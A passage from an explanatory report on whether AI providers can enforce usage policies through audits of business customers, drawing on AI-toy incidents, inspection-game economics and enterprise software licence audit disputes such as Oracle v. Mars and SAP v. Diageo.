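OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG reported the problem, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). Futurism reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told PIRG the company had suspended FoloToy for violating OpenAI's policies. FoloToy said it was suspending sales of all its products while it carried out an internal safety audit. Nobody has reported that OpenAI audited FoloToy before or after the suspension.

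OpenAI probably had the bear's recent GPT-4o conversations in its abuse-monitoring logs, unless FoloToy had special approval to limit logging. OpenAI also says that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors, but it has not said publicly whether they flagged the bear before PIRG did. If they missed it, one possible reason is that a frank explanation of a fetish may be acceptable when an adult asks for it. The bear's explanation was a breach because the product was for children, and a system would have to detect that from the toymaker's instructions or from the way the bear's users talked.

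OpenAI might have known this from the start if it had asked. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* describes how PIRG's researchers signed up as developers with five model companies in 2026. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little beyond basic details such as an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each time. A developer could lie on a form, but a toymaker that answered honestly would at least have told the provider where to look.

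Events after the suspension are harder to establish. AFP found the bear still on sale after FoloToy had announced the halt, and FoloToy's website now listed Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, as the source of its chatbot. FoloToy then announced that it was restarting sales after "a full week" of review and testing, and its web portal offered customers OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models. Landymore asked both companies whether OpenAI had restored access, and neither replied. The following year, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy was still cut off, even though FoloToy continued to advertise GPT-5.1.

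FoloToy may have advertised a model it did not use, or it may have regained access without OpenAI noticing. Inspecting its invoices and software settings would probably show which. But an audit right in the original contract would help only if it outlasted the contract. Anthropic's terms, for comparison, do not list the duty to answer questions among the sections that survive termination.

### Other cases

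In December 2025 PIRG's testers reported on another toy, the Alilo Smart AI bunny, sold for children aged three and up. According to Futurism, the bunny "purports" to run on a small version of GPT-4o. "Purports" is appropriate because a tester can record what a toy says but usually has to take the maker's word for which model produced it.

PIRG also found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini models, although Google forbids developers from using them in products for minors. The claims were in the toys' advertising, so finding them required no testing. Either the sellers were breaking Google's rules or making false claims about their products, and Google would want to know which.

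Journalists made the next discoveries. In November 2026 NBC News tested a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, which graphically described massacres and sexual violence. *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores after NBC contacted them, while Amazon was still selling it. *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Amazon had also pulled AI toys aimed at children by early December.

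That same November, the BBC found that an AI plush toy for three-year-olds had answered a question about sex with a message meant for people at risk of self-harm (Stan, 2026, *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*). Nobody could find out who made the toy, and a parent who wanted to complain to the model's provider would not have known which provider to contact. The provider might be able to identify the maker from its billing records, but only after somebody had told it which account to look for.

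Outsiders exposed all of these problems by testing the toys or reading the sellers' claims. None of the cases came from a contractual audit, and no provider has said publicly that its own monitoring found one first. Monitoring may still catch breaches that never become public, because a provider that warns or suspends a business customer has little reason to announce it, while consumer groups and journalists publish what they find. The public cases are therefore a poor guide to how many breaches monitoring catches, but they show that some products stayed on sale until an outsider noticed the problems.

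Toys are also unusually easy for outsiders to check. Anyone can buy one, ask it questions and film the answers. Few outsiders could do the same with a bank's internal loan assistant, and they could test the chat service only partly. A journalist could pose as a user in crisis and record what the app replied and whether anybody followed up. But that would take a reviewer's attention away from people in real danger, and it would show only how the firm handled one conversation. To learn how the firm handled other messages, the journalist would need the review log or an employee willing to talk.

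## When does the chance of an audit change what a customer does?

An audit right would let a provider ask the chat firm for its review log. But no provider could inspect every customer every year, so the right would have to work mostly by deterrence, with the firm keeping its promise because somebody might check. Economists and game theorists have studied deterrence since the 1960s, mostly for criminals, taxpayers and arms-control treaties. In their models, a modest chance of an audit can be enough to make the firm comply. It is harder to get the provider to carry out audits that it expects to find nothing.

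### The customer's choice

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic decision. A person commits an offence if the expected benefit, after allowing for the chance of punishment, is greater than what the person could get by doing something else. The same reasoning applies to a business customer that is thinking of cutting a safeguard. Let g be what the customer gains by cutting it, p the chance of an audit, d the chance that the audit detects the breach, and L the customer's loss if it does. A customer that cares only about its average profit will comply if

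p × d × L ≥ g

Suppose the chat firm could save $200,000 a year by closing its review desk at night. If the provider found out and cut off its access, the firm would lose $2 million in business. An audit has a 50% chance of detecting the closure. (These figures are invented.) If p is the chance of an audit in a given year, the firm will keep the desk open when p × 0.5 × $2 million is at least $200,000, so p must be at least 20%.

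The detection rate depends on what the auditor looks at. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an auditor who can check eight of a company's 20 controls and spots a problem in a checked control 80% of the time. A given problem then has a 32% chance of being found in one audit and a 69% chance over three annual audits. The paper recommends improving detection and targeting over adding auditors. In its formula, doubling the number of controls checked helps as much as doubling the chance of spotting a problem in each one, so the case for this advice is that automated checks cost less than extra auditors. An auditor of the chat firm might go straight to the night-time entries in the review log and compare them with payroll. If that raised d from 0.5 to 0.8, a 12.5% chance of an audit would be enough.

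In Becker's formula, doubling the penalty deters a customer as much as doubling the chance of detection. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought the chance of detection mattered more, but he knew of no prominent theory that explained why. One possible explanation is that a heavier penalty also changes how hard the inspector tries.

### The provider's choice

So far we have treated the chance of an audit as fixed. In reality the provider decides whether an audit is worth its cost, and the customer knows this. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s. More recently, *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) applies such a game to checks on whether AI operators have properly removed data from their trained models. Its two players choose without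 seeing each other's choice, because real audits are often unannounced.

Let c be the cost of an audit, here $50,000, and B the provider's benefit from catching a breach, here $400,000. The provider might benefit by stopping the breach before it leads to a lawsuit or scandal. The table gives the average result for each side.

| | Provider audits | Provider doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its promise | Firm: $0; provider: −$50,000 | Firm: $0; provider: $0 |
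| Firm breaks its promise | Firm: −$800,000; provider: +$150,000 | Firm: +$200,000; provider: $0 |

These figures leave out any harm that a breach does to the provider whether or not it audits.

In every cell of the table, one side could do better by changing its choice. If the firm is sure to keep its promise, the provider saves money by not auditing. If the provider never audits, the firm closes the desk. Once the desk is closed, an audit is worthwhile, and once audits are certain, the firm opens the desk again. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, shows that a game with this circular pattern has a mixed equilibrium, in which the provider audits at random and the firm cheats at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its own.

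The firm has nothing to gain either way when p × d × L equals g. The provider has nothing to gain either way when the average benefit of an audit equals its cost, that is, when q × d × B equals c, where q is the chance that the firm is in breach. Rearranging these gives the two equilibrium rates:

p* = g / (d × L) = $200,000 / $1,000,000 = 20%

q* = c / (d × B) = $50,000 / $200,000 = 25%

If the provider had 100 customers like the chat firm, 25 would be breaking their promises in a typical year. The provider would audit 20 customers, about five of which would be in breach, and would catch two or three of those, so it would miss nine out of ten of all breaches. It would spend $1 million on audits and get about $1 million in benefits.

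The outcome is far worse if the provider gains little from catching a breach. Suppose B falls to $40,000. Even if the provider knew that a customer was in breach, an audit would bring in only $20,000 on average and cost $50,000, so the provider would never audit. Customers, knowing this, would always breach. In this example, the same happens whenever B is below $100,000, however large the penalty and however broad the audit right.

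Auditing a compliant customer may also lose the provider some goodwill. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) include such a loss in a similar game, which they use to train one AI model to solve problems and another to decide when its answers need checking. If each audit of a compliant customer cost the provider an extra $50,000 in goodwill, the breach rate in the chat example would rise from 25% to 40%, because the provider would need a higher chance of finding a breach before it was willing to audit.

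Agarwal and colleagues also point out that players who adjust their behaviour gradually may not settle at the equilibrium rates. A provider and its customers might instead alternate between strict years and lax ones. A provider that audits heavily after a scandal and then loses interest would fit that pattern.

### Why a heavier penalty may not help

In this game, raising the penalty has no effect on the breach rate. If L doubles to $4 million, the audit rate p* falls from 20% to 10%, but the breach rate q* stays at 25%, because L isn't in the formula for q*. The heavier penalty would deter customers at first. Audits would then find very little, so the provider would do fewer of them, until breaching the contract was worth the risk again. With 100 customers, there would still be 25 breaches, and the provider would catch about one a year instead of two or three.

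Tsebelis (1990) made this argument about criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, and concluded that the way to reduce crime is to change what the police gain and lose by enforcing the law. For a provider, that means making audits cheaper or more accurate, or gaining more from a successful one. Halving the cost of an audit would halve the breach rate. Raising the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.8 would cut breaches from 25% to about 16%, and the provider would need fewer audits. Tsebelis (1993) reached the same result in *Penalty and Crime* when each side was unsure about the other and when the players had more than two options.

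Tsebelis's result depends on who receives the penalty. If the customer pays a fine to the inspector, a larger fine raises B as well as L, and the breach rate falls. The auditor in *Governing AI Forgetting* counts fines as income, and Microsoft gets some of the same benefit when a licence audit leads to extra sales. But an AI provider that cuts off the chat firm collects nothing and loses a paying customer.

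Laboratory evidence gives some support to fines. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) had people play an inspection game and found that fines deterred non-compliance, as standard theory predicted for their version of the game. In a briefing on the experiment, *Bankers, beware*, they report that employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses for good work, although workers were worse off and only employers gained. The deterrent effect is compatible with Tsebelis's argument if the fines also made inspection more rewarding.

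*Does Punishment Matter?* challenges Tsebelis more directly. It rebuilds his game using findings from mostly British criminal justice research, and concludes that harsher punishment may affect offending, though less reliably than rewards for people who obey the law. Tsebelis's claim is probably too strong as a general rule, but it is still a good reason to doubt that a provider can make up for rare audits with a harsher contractual penalty.

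### Committing to audits in advance

The provider in this game decides on each audit separately, after the customer has chosen whether to cheat, so an audit's only value is what it might find. If the provider could commit in advance to a fixed audit rate, it could influence the customer's choice.

Suppose the provider promises to audit 21% of its customers each year, chosen at random. A customer that closed its review desk would save $200,000 but lose $210,000 on average, so it keeps the desk open. The audits cost the provider about $10,000 per customer. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, an idea that von Stengel credits to the mathematician Michael Maschler. The inspector inspects about as often as before, but the other side stops breaking the rules.

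Heavier penalties work again under such a commitment, because the provider can no longer respond to them by auditing less. If L were $4 million, the provider would need to audit just over 10% of customers, at a cost of about $5,000 per customer.

Without a commitment to audit, a quarter of customers would be in breach. The provider therefore gains by committing if a breach does it more than about $42,000 of harm, since a quarter of that is roughly what the audits cost per customer. If the benefit of catching a breach is only $40,000, every customer would be in breach without the commitment, so the threshold falls to about $10,500. A provider that would never find a single audit worthwhile might therefore still gain by promising to do many.

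The provider's promise to audit customers is hard to keep. Once every customer complies, audits find nothing but still cost $50,000 each, so the provider will be tempted to skip a few. If customers suspect it is skipping audits, they will start cheating again. The provider could make its promise more believable by paying an independent auditor in advance, having an outsider randomly select the customers to audit, and publishing how many audits took place.

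Committing to a level of enforcement in advance isn't always the best policy. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) compares an enforcer that does this with one that waits to see how serious a violation is. The second can match its effort to the violation, and it does better when penalties are low enough. Waiting suits breaches that a provider can observe, such as a toy seller advertising its use of a model that the provider bans from children's products. It doesn't suit the chat firm's breach, which the provider can't observe until somebody inspects.

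The timing of audits also matters. Von Stengel analyses games in which an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over several periods. The other side can count the visits, so it can break the rules freely after the last one. If the inspector has one visit in twelve months and the penalty equals the gain from a violation, the inspector should visit in January with a probability of one in 13. The probability rises with each month that passes without a visit, reaching one in three in November and certainty in December.

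If a contract allowed only one audit a year, a chat firm audited in January could close its night desk in February, knowing that no auditor would return that year. But an auditor can read old review logs, whereas von Stengel's inspector can detect only a violation that is happening during the visit. The firm would therefore still be taking a risk in February if it had to keep its records and might be audited again the next year.

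### Using the customer's own reports

A provider could save money by asking customers about their compliance and auditing only some of the answers. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which one side knows the outcome and the other can learn it only if someone pays for a check. A company, for example, knows its own profits better than its lender does. Townsend first considered contracts in which checks are either certain or ruled out. The best of these resembles an ordinary loan. The company pays a fixed amount, and nobody checks its books unless it reports that it did too badly to pay in full.

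The lender checks bad reports because a borrower could save money by making a false one. The chat firm instead saves money by falsely reporting that it reviewed every crisis message, so the provider needs to check the good reports. But nearly every customer is likely to report a clean record, and the provider can't afford to audit them all.

Townsend shows that random checks can be better for both sides than guaranteed ones, because a guaranteed check is often more than enough to discourage lying. If the chat firm were sure of an audit, it would expect to lose $1 million by cheating, five times what it would save. A one-in-five chance of an audit gives it the same reason to comply as a sure loss of $200,000, at a fifth of the auditing cost. Townsend's scheme also relies on commitment, since both sides have to trust that audits will happen at the agreed rate. He imagines a device, such as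 an urn, that draws at that rate.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, add an incentive to confess by letting people who report their own violations pay a smaller penalty for certain instead of risking a large one. With a 21% chance of an audit, a customer that hides a breach expects to lose $210,000. If the provider charged $205,000 for a confessed breach, the customer would lose slightly less by confessing, but still more than the $200,000 it saved by breaching.

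The provider would then need fewer audits. If 30 of the 100 customers could each save $300,000 by closing their desks, a 21% audit rate wouldn't deter them. But if all 30 confessed, the provider would only have to select from the other 70, so it would do about 15 audits instead of 21 and save roughly $300,000. It would also know which desks had closed and could press those customers to reopen them. The customers would gain too, because businesses that dislike risk would rather pay a known sum than face a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 million.

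If the provider never audits, a customer that has broken the contract risks nothing by staying silent, and no discount will persuade it to confess. The penalty for confessing must also be mild. If the provider's only response to a breach is to end the contract, a firm that confesses is certain to lose $2 million. The provider could instead offer a cure period, which would let a firm that reports a closed desk keep its access while it hires new staff. How often companies actually confess is an empirical question.

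### When customers improve only what the auditor measures

An audit can also change behaviour in ways the provider doesn't want. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined jobs that combine several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Their main example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests didn't measure. Some teachers might also cheat. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

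The chat firm would face similar temptations if an auditor measured what share of flagged messages staff reviewed, and how quickly. Reviewers could open and close each message without helping anybody. The firm could also make its filter less sensitive. If the filter in the earlier example flagged 700 messages a month instead of 1,000, the reviewers could keep up easily and the log would look excellent, but at least half of the 1,400 or so crisis messages would get no human attention.

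Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should offer weaker rewards for a measurable task when employees must divide their attention between it and tasks that are hard to measure, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best. By the same logic, a provider that can measure the speed of reviews but not their quality should be careful about punishing slow ones.

Their model suggests two other remedies. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that the first worker has no unmeasured tasks to neglect. The chat firm could have the filter run by a separate team that isn't responsible for the speed of reviews. An employer can also restrict activities that compete with the work it cares about. A provider might forbid the firm from loosening its filter without permission, and an auditor could check the filter's settings history for violations.

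### Where the theory fits AI deployments badly

These deterrence models all assume a customer knows whether it is breaking the rules. The chat firm might not know whether its filter is missing crises, and the threat of an audit can't deter a breach the firm doesn't know about. If 25 of the provider's 100 customers had faulty filters without knowing it, random audits at the 21% rate would find only two or three of them a year.

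The threat might persuade some firms to test their filters. But testing costs money and might reveal a breach that the firm would have to report, so a firm that expected harsh treatment might prefer not to test. When a breach is an honest mistake, an audit is useful mainly because both companies learn what is wrong, and the provider would probably learn more by offering time to fix the problem than by threatening to end the contract.

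The models also tend to leave out false findings of breach. Clinicians can disagree about which messages were crises, so an auditor could find a breach where there was none. Let e be the chance of this in an audit of a compliant customer. Compliance then protects the customer less, and the condition for deterrence becomes p × (d − e) × L ≥ g. If e is 10%, the provider in the example has to audit 25% of customers instead of 20%. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which derives the best audit policies for several settings, leaves noisy and partial verification as an open problem.

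Customers also differ in ways that a provider can't easily see. A large service that saved $1.2 million by closing its desk would do so even if it were certain of an audit, because its expected loss would be only $1 million. A start-up about to run out of money has little to lose, and so does a firm that can switch to another model in a week. Inside a larger firm, the manager who cancels the night shift may be trying to meet a budget target, while the owners would bear the loss of the contract.

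A provider could still use what it knows to choose which customers to audit. If only 40 of its 100 customers had made promises that were expensive to keep, giving just those 40 a 21% chance of an audit would cost $420,000 a year, instead of $1.05 million for all 100. This works only if the other 60 have little to gain by cheating, because they would soon realise that nobody was checking them.

Finally, a customer can respond to the odds of an audit only if it has some idea what they are. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) treats imperfect knowledge of those odds as a separate problem in the theory of enforcement. The chat firm would know the odds under the standard terms of Anthropic or OpenAI, because the chance of a contractual audit is zero.

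## What have enterprise software audits shown?

Companies that sell databases and other software to large businesses often audit their customers. Like AI providers, they license a product under a contract that limits how customers may use it, and they can't watch customers use it. Their record shows that customers will accept frequent contractual audits, but also that the two sides easily come to disagree about what an auditor may examine. It also suggests that vendors audit so often because audits bring in money.

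### From the notice letter to the settlement

A licence audit starts with a letter, such as the one IBM sent to Winsopia, an English company that licensed its mainframe software. IBM's request later came before a court. *Reverse-engineering and disassembly of IBM mainframe software in breach of software licence* (Armstrong and Sainter, 2025) reports that Winsopia had 30 days to list its IBM programs and the machines that stored or ran them, supply a diagram of how the machines connected, and name everyone with access.

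The vendor then measures what the customer is using. It may ask the customer to run scripts (small programs) that search servers and record what they find. The auditor compares the results with what the customer bought, and the vendor prices any shortfall.

Customers often dispute an audit's count of the licences they use. Fairview Health Services, a non-profit health system in Minnesota, told Quest Software at the end of 2019 that it was cancelling its annual support. Quest asked for an audit almost immediately. Within two months it had concluded that Fairview was using 69,064 licences beyond the about 38,000 it had bought, and it wanted $4.18 million. This account comes from Mondaq's *Quest customer files DJ action over predatory audit tactics*, which relies on Fairview's own complaint to a federal court.

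Quest and Fairview had signed one contract in 2004 and another in 2015, and according to ITAM Review's *Quest software audit goes to court* (2020), Fairview asked the court which one applied. Fairview also asked which accounts Quest could count, whether Quest could charge more than the price of the licences, and whether using too many licences was a breach of contract. The same trade publication's *Another Quest audit ends up in court* (2024) covers a similar dispute with HealthEquity, which argued that Quest could not apply terms it had changed after the sale.

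An auditor of an AI deployment would also have to work out which terms applied. When checking the chat firm's March reviews in October, for example, the auditor would need the standard terms in force in March if the provider had changed them since.

If the two sides can't agree, the vendor's lawyers send a demand letter. The law firm Hunton says the letter typically alleges breach of contract, and often copyright infringement too, and cites earlier cases to persuade the customer that it would lose in court. The customer can usually end the dispute by buying more licences.

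Under some contracts, a customer who exceeds the licensed use mainly owes more fees. When Quest sued the broadcaster DirecTV for running Quest's software on too many processors, a judge dismissed the copyright claim in 2011. The contract had a "true-up" clause that let DirecTV use more processors for an extra fee (Mondaq, 2019).

### How common and how costly audits are

The best recent figures come from Flexera's *State of ITAM Report*, a 2026 survey of 512 people who manage their organisations' software and hardware. Flexera sells licence-management tools and help with audits, so it benefits if companies worry about audits. It recruited respondents from an independent panel. Just over half worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees, so the results are weak evidence about firms as small as the chat service.

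Of these respondents, 48% said their organisation had been audited, or notified of an audit, in the past year. 44% estimated that their organisation had spent more than $1 million on vendor audits over three years, and 13% estimated $5 million or more. The question did not separate the cost of responding to an audit from the cost of licences bought to settle one, so the estimates may include both.

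Microsoft was the most active auditor. According to the report, Microsoft audited 64% of the organisations that were audited in the past year, which works out at about 31% of the whole sample. Flexera's press release, *Only 31% of Organizations Have Visibility into AI Software as Spend Surges* (2026), gives 64% as the share of all respondents that Microsoft had audited in the past three years. The survey asked about both periods, so both figures may be right.

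So a large Microsoft customer, unlike the chat firm, faces a real chance of an audit each year. It is harder to say whether these audits make customers more honest, because Flexera did not ask what the auditors found. But the audits have clearly made companies spend time on licensing, since the teams in the survey devoted 22% of their time to audits.

### Why customers often don't know where they stand

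Even with this effort, only 36% of respondents said they had complete visibility of their technology. A company can break a software licence unintentionally. Hofmeier (2017), in *SAP UK v. Diageo*, blames complex contract terms and pricing models, though Hofmeier worked for Flexera. Darrow (2015), in *Oracle plays hardball, so what else is new?*, adds that vendors encourage customers to try new features, which can lead them to use more than they have paid for.

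Such a misunderstanding was expensive for the drinks company Diageo. It had licensed business-management software from SAP since 2004, and RPC's *Software licensing* (2017) reports that it had paid SAP between £50 million and £61 million by November 2015. The fees depended on the number of "Named Users", meaning people authorised to access the software directly or indirectly.

Diageo later added two systems built on Salesforce technology, one for its sales representatives and one for its customers. Both exchanged data with the SAP software through a connecting program that Diageo had also licensed from SAP. Diageo thought that this licence covered the exchange. SAP thought that everyone using the new systems, including 5,800 of Diageo's customers, was now using its software too. It sued for about £54.5 million in additional fees (Computer Weekly's *High Court rules for SAP against Diageo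 in indirect licensing case* gives both figures), roughly as much as Diageo had paid in the previous eleven years.

In February 2017 the High Court in London agreed with SAP that this counted as use. According to Hunton & Williams' *Heightened Audit Risk for Users of mySAP ERP* (2017), the main test was whether the new systems could do their work without interacting with the SAP software. But the judge rejected SAP's argument that all the new users belonged in an expensive licence category, and left the question of how much Diageo owed for a later trial. The ruling therefore did not establish that Diageo owed £54.5 million.

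SAP and Diageo needed a judge to decide what "use" meant, even though both are large companies with good lawyers. A provider and the chat firm could similarly disagree about what "review" means. If a supervisor skims a list of 50 crisis messages, the firm might in good faith record 50 reviews, while the provider might count none.

### Mars v. Oracle

Oracle's audit of Mars, the confectionery company, is the best-documented licence audit because Mars sued and its court papers became public. Most of the available account therefore comes from Mars. Oracle did not respond to CIO's request for comment for the article *What does an Oracle audit look like*.

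Oracle began what it called a "license review" of Mars in September 2014. Mars ran about 2,000 Oracle databases (Thompson, 2016, *Mars Inc. sue Oracle over audit tactics*). Between May and September 2015, Mars gave Oracle 233,089 pages of documents. Under the contract, Oracle was to audit at its own expense, but Mars said it had paid to produce all of these documents.

The main dispute was over servers that ran no Oracle software. Mars used VMware, which divides one physical server into several virtual ones and can move a virtual server between machines. In August 2015 Oracle asserted that because Mars had VMware version 5.1 or later, it needed licences for these servers too, since an Oracle database could in principle move to any of them. Oracle wanted data on all those servers to work out the bill.

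Mars refused to supply this data. The contract let Oracle audit Mars's "use of the Programs", and Mars argued that a server without Oracle software could not be evidence of use. A law firm that reproduces the clause in an article on Mondaq agrees with Mars, though the firm offers to represent Oracle's customers in similar disputes.

Oracle also took a broad view of who counted as a user. According to Computer Weekly's *Mars court filings reveal extent of Oracle licence probe*, Oracle held that employees were still using Agile, a program for managing product information, if they exported records from it and worked on them in another company's software.

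Oracle then accused Mars of a material breach, saying that Mars had delayed unreasonably and refused to allow the review, and threatened to terminate the licence in 30 days. The contract allowed termination only if a material breach remained unfixed 30 days after written notice, and Mars said there was no breach to fix. But a company that runs 2,000 databases can't easily replace them in a month, so the threat was serious even if Oracle's legal position was weak.

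In October 2015 Mars took the unusual step of asking a San Francisco court to rule on how far Oracle's rights went and to block the termination in the meantime. The companies agreed to drop the case on 16 December, and Computer Weekly reported that they had settled. No judge decided whether Oracle could charge for servers that might one day run its software, so Oracle could still make the same argument to other customers. Robert Scott, a lawyer who advises companies on audits, told CIO that any Oracle customer under audit would receive letters like those sent to Mars.

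If an AI provider copied Oracle's clause and could audit only the chat firm's "use of the model", the firm could refuse to hand over records of crisis messages it had sent straight to a person, because those messages never reached the model. It might also argue that the whole review desk was outside the audit. The provider would need a clause naming the safeguards and records it wanted to see.

### How far an audit clause reaches

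Two English cases show how much the wording of an audit clause matters. In the first, 118 Data Resource had licensed a database of business contacts to IDS, a competitor. Osborne Clarke recounts that after 118 learned IDS had sublicensed part of the database in breach of the contract, 118 tried to enforce a clause that allowed its representative to enter IDS's premises and check compliance. It asked for IDS's customer contracts and financial records.

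In 2014 a judge declined to order the inspection before trial, because the clause did not explain how an inspection would work. The judge also held that, even if the clause was enforceable, it covered only how IDS stored and used the database and gave 118 no right to see customers' names or prices. SCL's *Audit Clauses in Licences* (2014), by solicitors from the firm that represented IDS, emphasises that the clause had no safeguards for confidential information. AI providers could face the same objection, since some offer consumer chatbots and may compete with the companies they would be inspecting.

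The second case, IBM's dispute with Winsopia, is the closest of these examples to a safety audit because IBM was checking Winsopia's conduct. Winsopia took its licence in 2013. Its affiliate LzLabs was developing a product that would let businesses run mainframe applications without an IBM mainframe. The licence prohibited reverse engineering (taking a program apart to learn how it works), and IBM suspected that Winsopia was doing this for LzLabs.

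IBM's clause covered much more than 118's. The High Court's judgment in *IBM United Kingdom Limited v LzLabs GmbH & Ors* shows that IBM could verify compliance with the agreement's terms generally, not just the fees. Winsopia had to "create, retain, and provide" records proving its compliance until two years after the licence ended. An AI provider would need a similar term to check on a customer it had cut off, such as FoloToy.

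IBM made its request in January 2021, after a first letter from its parent company. Besides the technical information, it wanted written confirmation that nobody at LzLabs had used its software. Winsopia refused, objecting that 30 days was too short, especially during the pandemic, that IBM had not identified the terms it was checking, and that IBM was seeking a commercial advantage. IBM terminated the licence in February.

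In March 2025 the court ruled for IBM on all of these points. IBM did not have to explain why it wanted the information, and 30 days was reasonable because Winsopia could have found most of it with simple electronic searches. Winsopia breached the contract by refusing, and IBM was entitled to end it. The Court of Appeal later refused permission to appeal, according to Casemine's *LZLabs v IBM*.

But the audit gave IBM none of the information it had asked for. The breaches went back to 2013, and the judge found that IBM could not reasonably have discovered their concealment before August 2020 (Global Legal Post's *Win for Quinn Emanuel as IBM bests LzLabs*). IBM proved the breaches only by suing, and the judge heard 20 factual witnesses and four technical experts at trial.

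Evidence from the trial suggests that a safety audit that checks only whether a policy exists could miss that nobody is following it. Winsopia and LzLabs had written codes of conduct that restricted contact between their staff. But visitors from LzLabs had passes that opened the mainframe room for several years, and Winsopia's general manager agreed in court that nobody supervised them. The codes also required notes of discussions between the two companies' staff, but there was no evidence that anybody had taken any.

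Armstrong and Sainter conclude from the case that a customer that refuses an audit may give the vendor grounds to terminate before the vendor can prove any other breach. This would matter more to a provider whose negotiated contract allowed termination only for a proven breach than to Anthropic, whose standard terms already let it drop a customer without proving one.

### Audits as a way to sell

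A software vendor earns money when an audit finds a license shortfall, so it has a reason to look hard for one. In *City of Sunrise Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Oracle*, shareholders alleged that between 2017 and 2018 Oracle misled investors about why its cloud business was growing, and that some of the growth came from an audit-based sales tactic known as "Audit, Bargain, Close".

According to the complaint, Oracle installed software with features already switched on that could put customers over their licence limits without their knowledge. It then audited those customers and threatened very large penalties. Oracle would reduce or drop the penalty if the customer bought a short cloud subscription, which the customer often had no intention of using. Oracle could then report the subscription as cloud revenue.

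The shareholders relied on eleven former Oracle employees, whose accounts appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2021). A regional sales director said at least 80% of cloud revenue in the Middle East and Africa came from deals tied to licence compliance. A sales consultant in California said the tactics became less effective in late 2017, as customers learned about them and hired outside advisers.

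Oracle denied coercing anyone and pointed out that it had met its cloud forecasts in every quarter of the period, as The Register (2019) reported. The judge had dismissed an earlier version of the suit, and in the 2021 order let only part of the new one proceed. The judge held that Oracle had no general duty to tell investors about its sales practices, since it had "sold real products for real money". But the judge also reasoned that once Oracle's executives had credited the growth to the quality of the products, investors would have wanted to know about the audits.

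In the order, the court considered whether the allegations were detailed enough to go forward. Oracle settled for $17.5 million before any trial (Eslinger, 2022, *Oracle Investors Strike $17.5M Deal In Securities Fraud Suit*), so no court decided whether the former employees were right. Their accounts are consistent and come from several regions, which makes it hard to dismiss them all, but their estimates of the revenue involved are less reliable.

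### The vendors' case

Vendors have a good argument for auditing, even if some abuse the right. When software runs on a customer's own machines, the vendor often can't tell how much the customer is using, and a customer that underpays has little reason to say so. Darrow notes that Oracle, SAP and Microsoft simply want to be paid for what their customers use. A customer that pays in full also has an interest in audits if its competitors underpay.

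The court cases support part of this argument. SAP was right that Diageo needed to pay more, though Diageo seems to have misread its contract in good faith. Winsopia is a better example of deliberate cheating. In *IBM United Kingdom Limited v LZLabs GmbH & Ors*, the judge found that Winsopia, LzLabs and the group's main investor had taken part in an unlawful conspiracy (O'Farrell, 2025). A provider that trusted every customer's assurances would eventually have a customer that cheated deliberately.

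However, these disputes are a poor guide to the typical audit. Companies go to court when the sums are large or relations have broken down, and most of the commentary comes from lawyers and consultants whom customers pay for help. If a customer owed a modest amount and paid it, the audit would leave no public record.

### What carries over to safety

Licence audits mainly measure how much a customer uses the software. An AI provider that sells access through its API does not need this, because it charges by the amount of text processed and its own systems already count the customer's use. It would audit only to judge conduct, as IBM did. Conduct is harder to prove than the number of installations, which Fairview and Quest at least agreed could be counted.

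The two cases also differ in whether payment could settle the problem. DirecTV could run extra copies if it paid for them, and both companies could be content with that result. A provider could not sensibly sell the chat firm the right to ignore people in crisis. The firm would have to change how it worked, and someone would have to check again later that it had.

AI providers also have less incentive to audit than software vendors do. A software vendor that finds a shortfall can bill the customer for it and keep the customer, whereas an AI provider that finds a breach may have to drop the customer. In the inspection game, that loss can be enough to stop the provider from auditing at all. The high audit rate in Flexera's survey is therefore weak evidence that AI providers would use an audit right. Customers have complained that Oracle looked too hard for breaches, but the greater danger for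 AI safety is that providers will audit too little.

The habit of keeping records may carry over better. Large companies employ people to track their licences partly because they expect vendors to ask. If the chat firm expected someone to ask for its review log, it would have a reason to keep a good one, and the log might also help its managers notice a missed crisis. But a firm with a dozen employees could not produce 233,089 pages, as Mars did, so an audit clause for small deployers would need to limit how much the provider can demand.

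Software companies also use tips to decide whom to investigate. Their trade group, the Business Software Alliance, has long advertised cash rewards for people who report unlicensed software at work, with payment depending on a settlement. An AI provider could also offer rewards for reporting breaches. For example, a reviewer whose night shifts had stopped would know about the breach long before any auditor, and could say which weeks of the log to check. The provider would have to pay the reward from its own funds, because a safety breach produces no licence fees to share. It would also have to expect some false reports from people with a grudge, and ensure that the firm's confidentiality agreements did not stop employees from reporting real breaches.

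## What has the supervision of franchisees shown?

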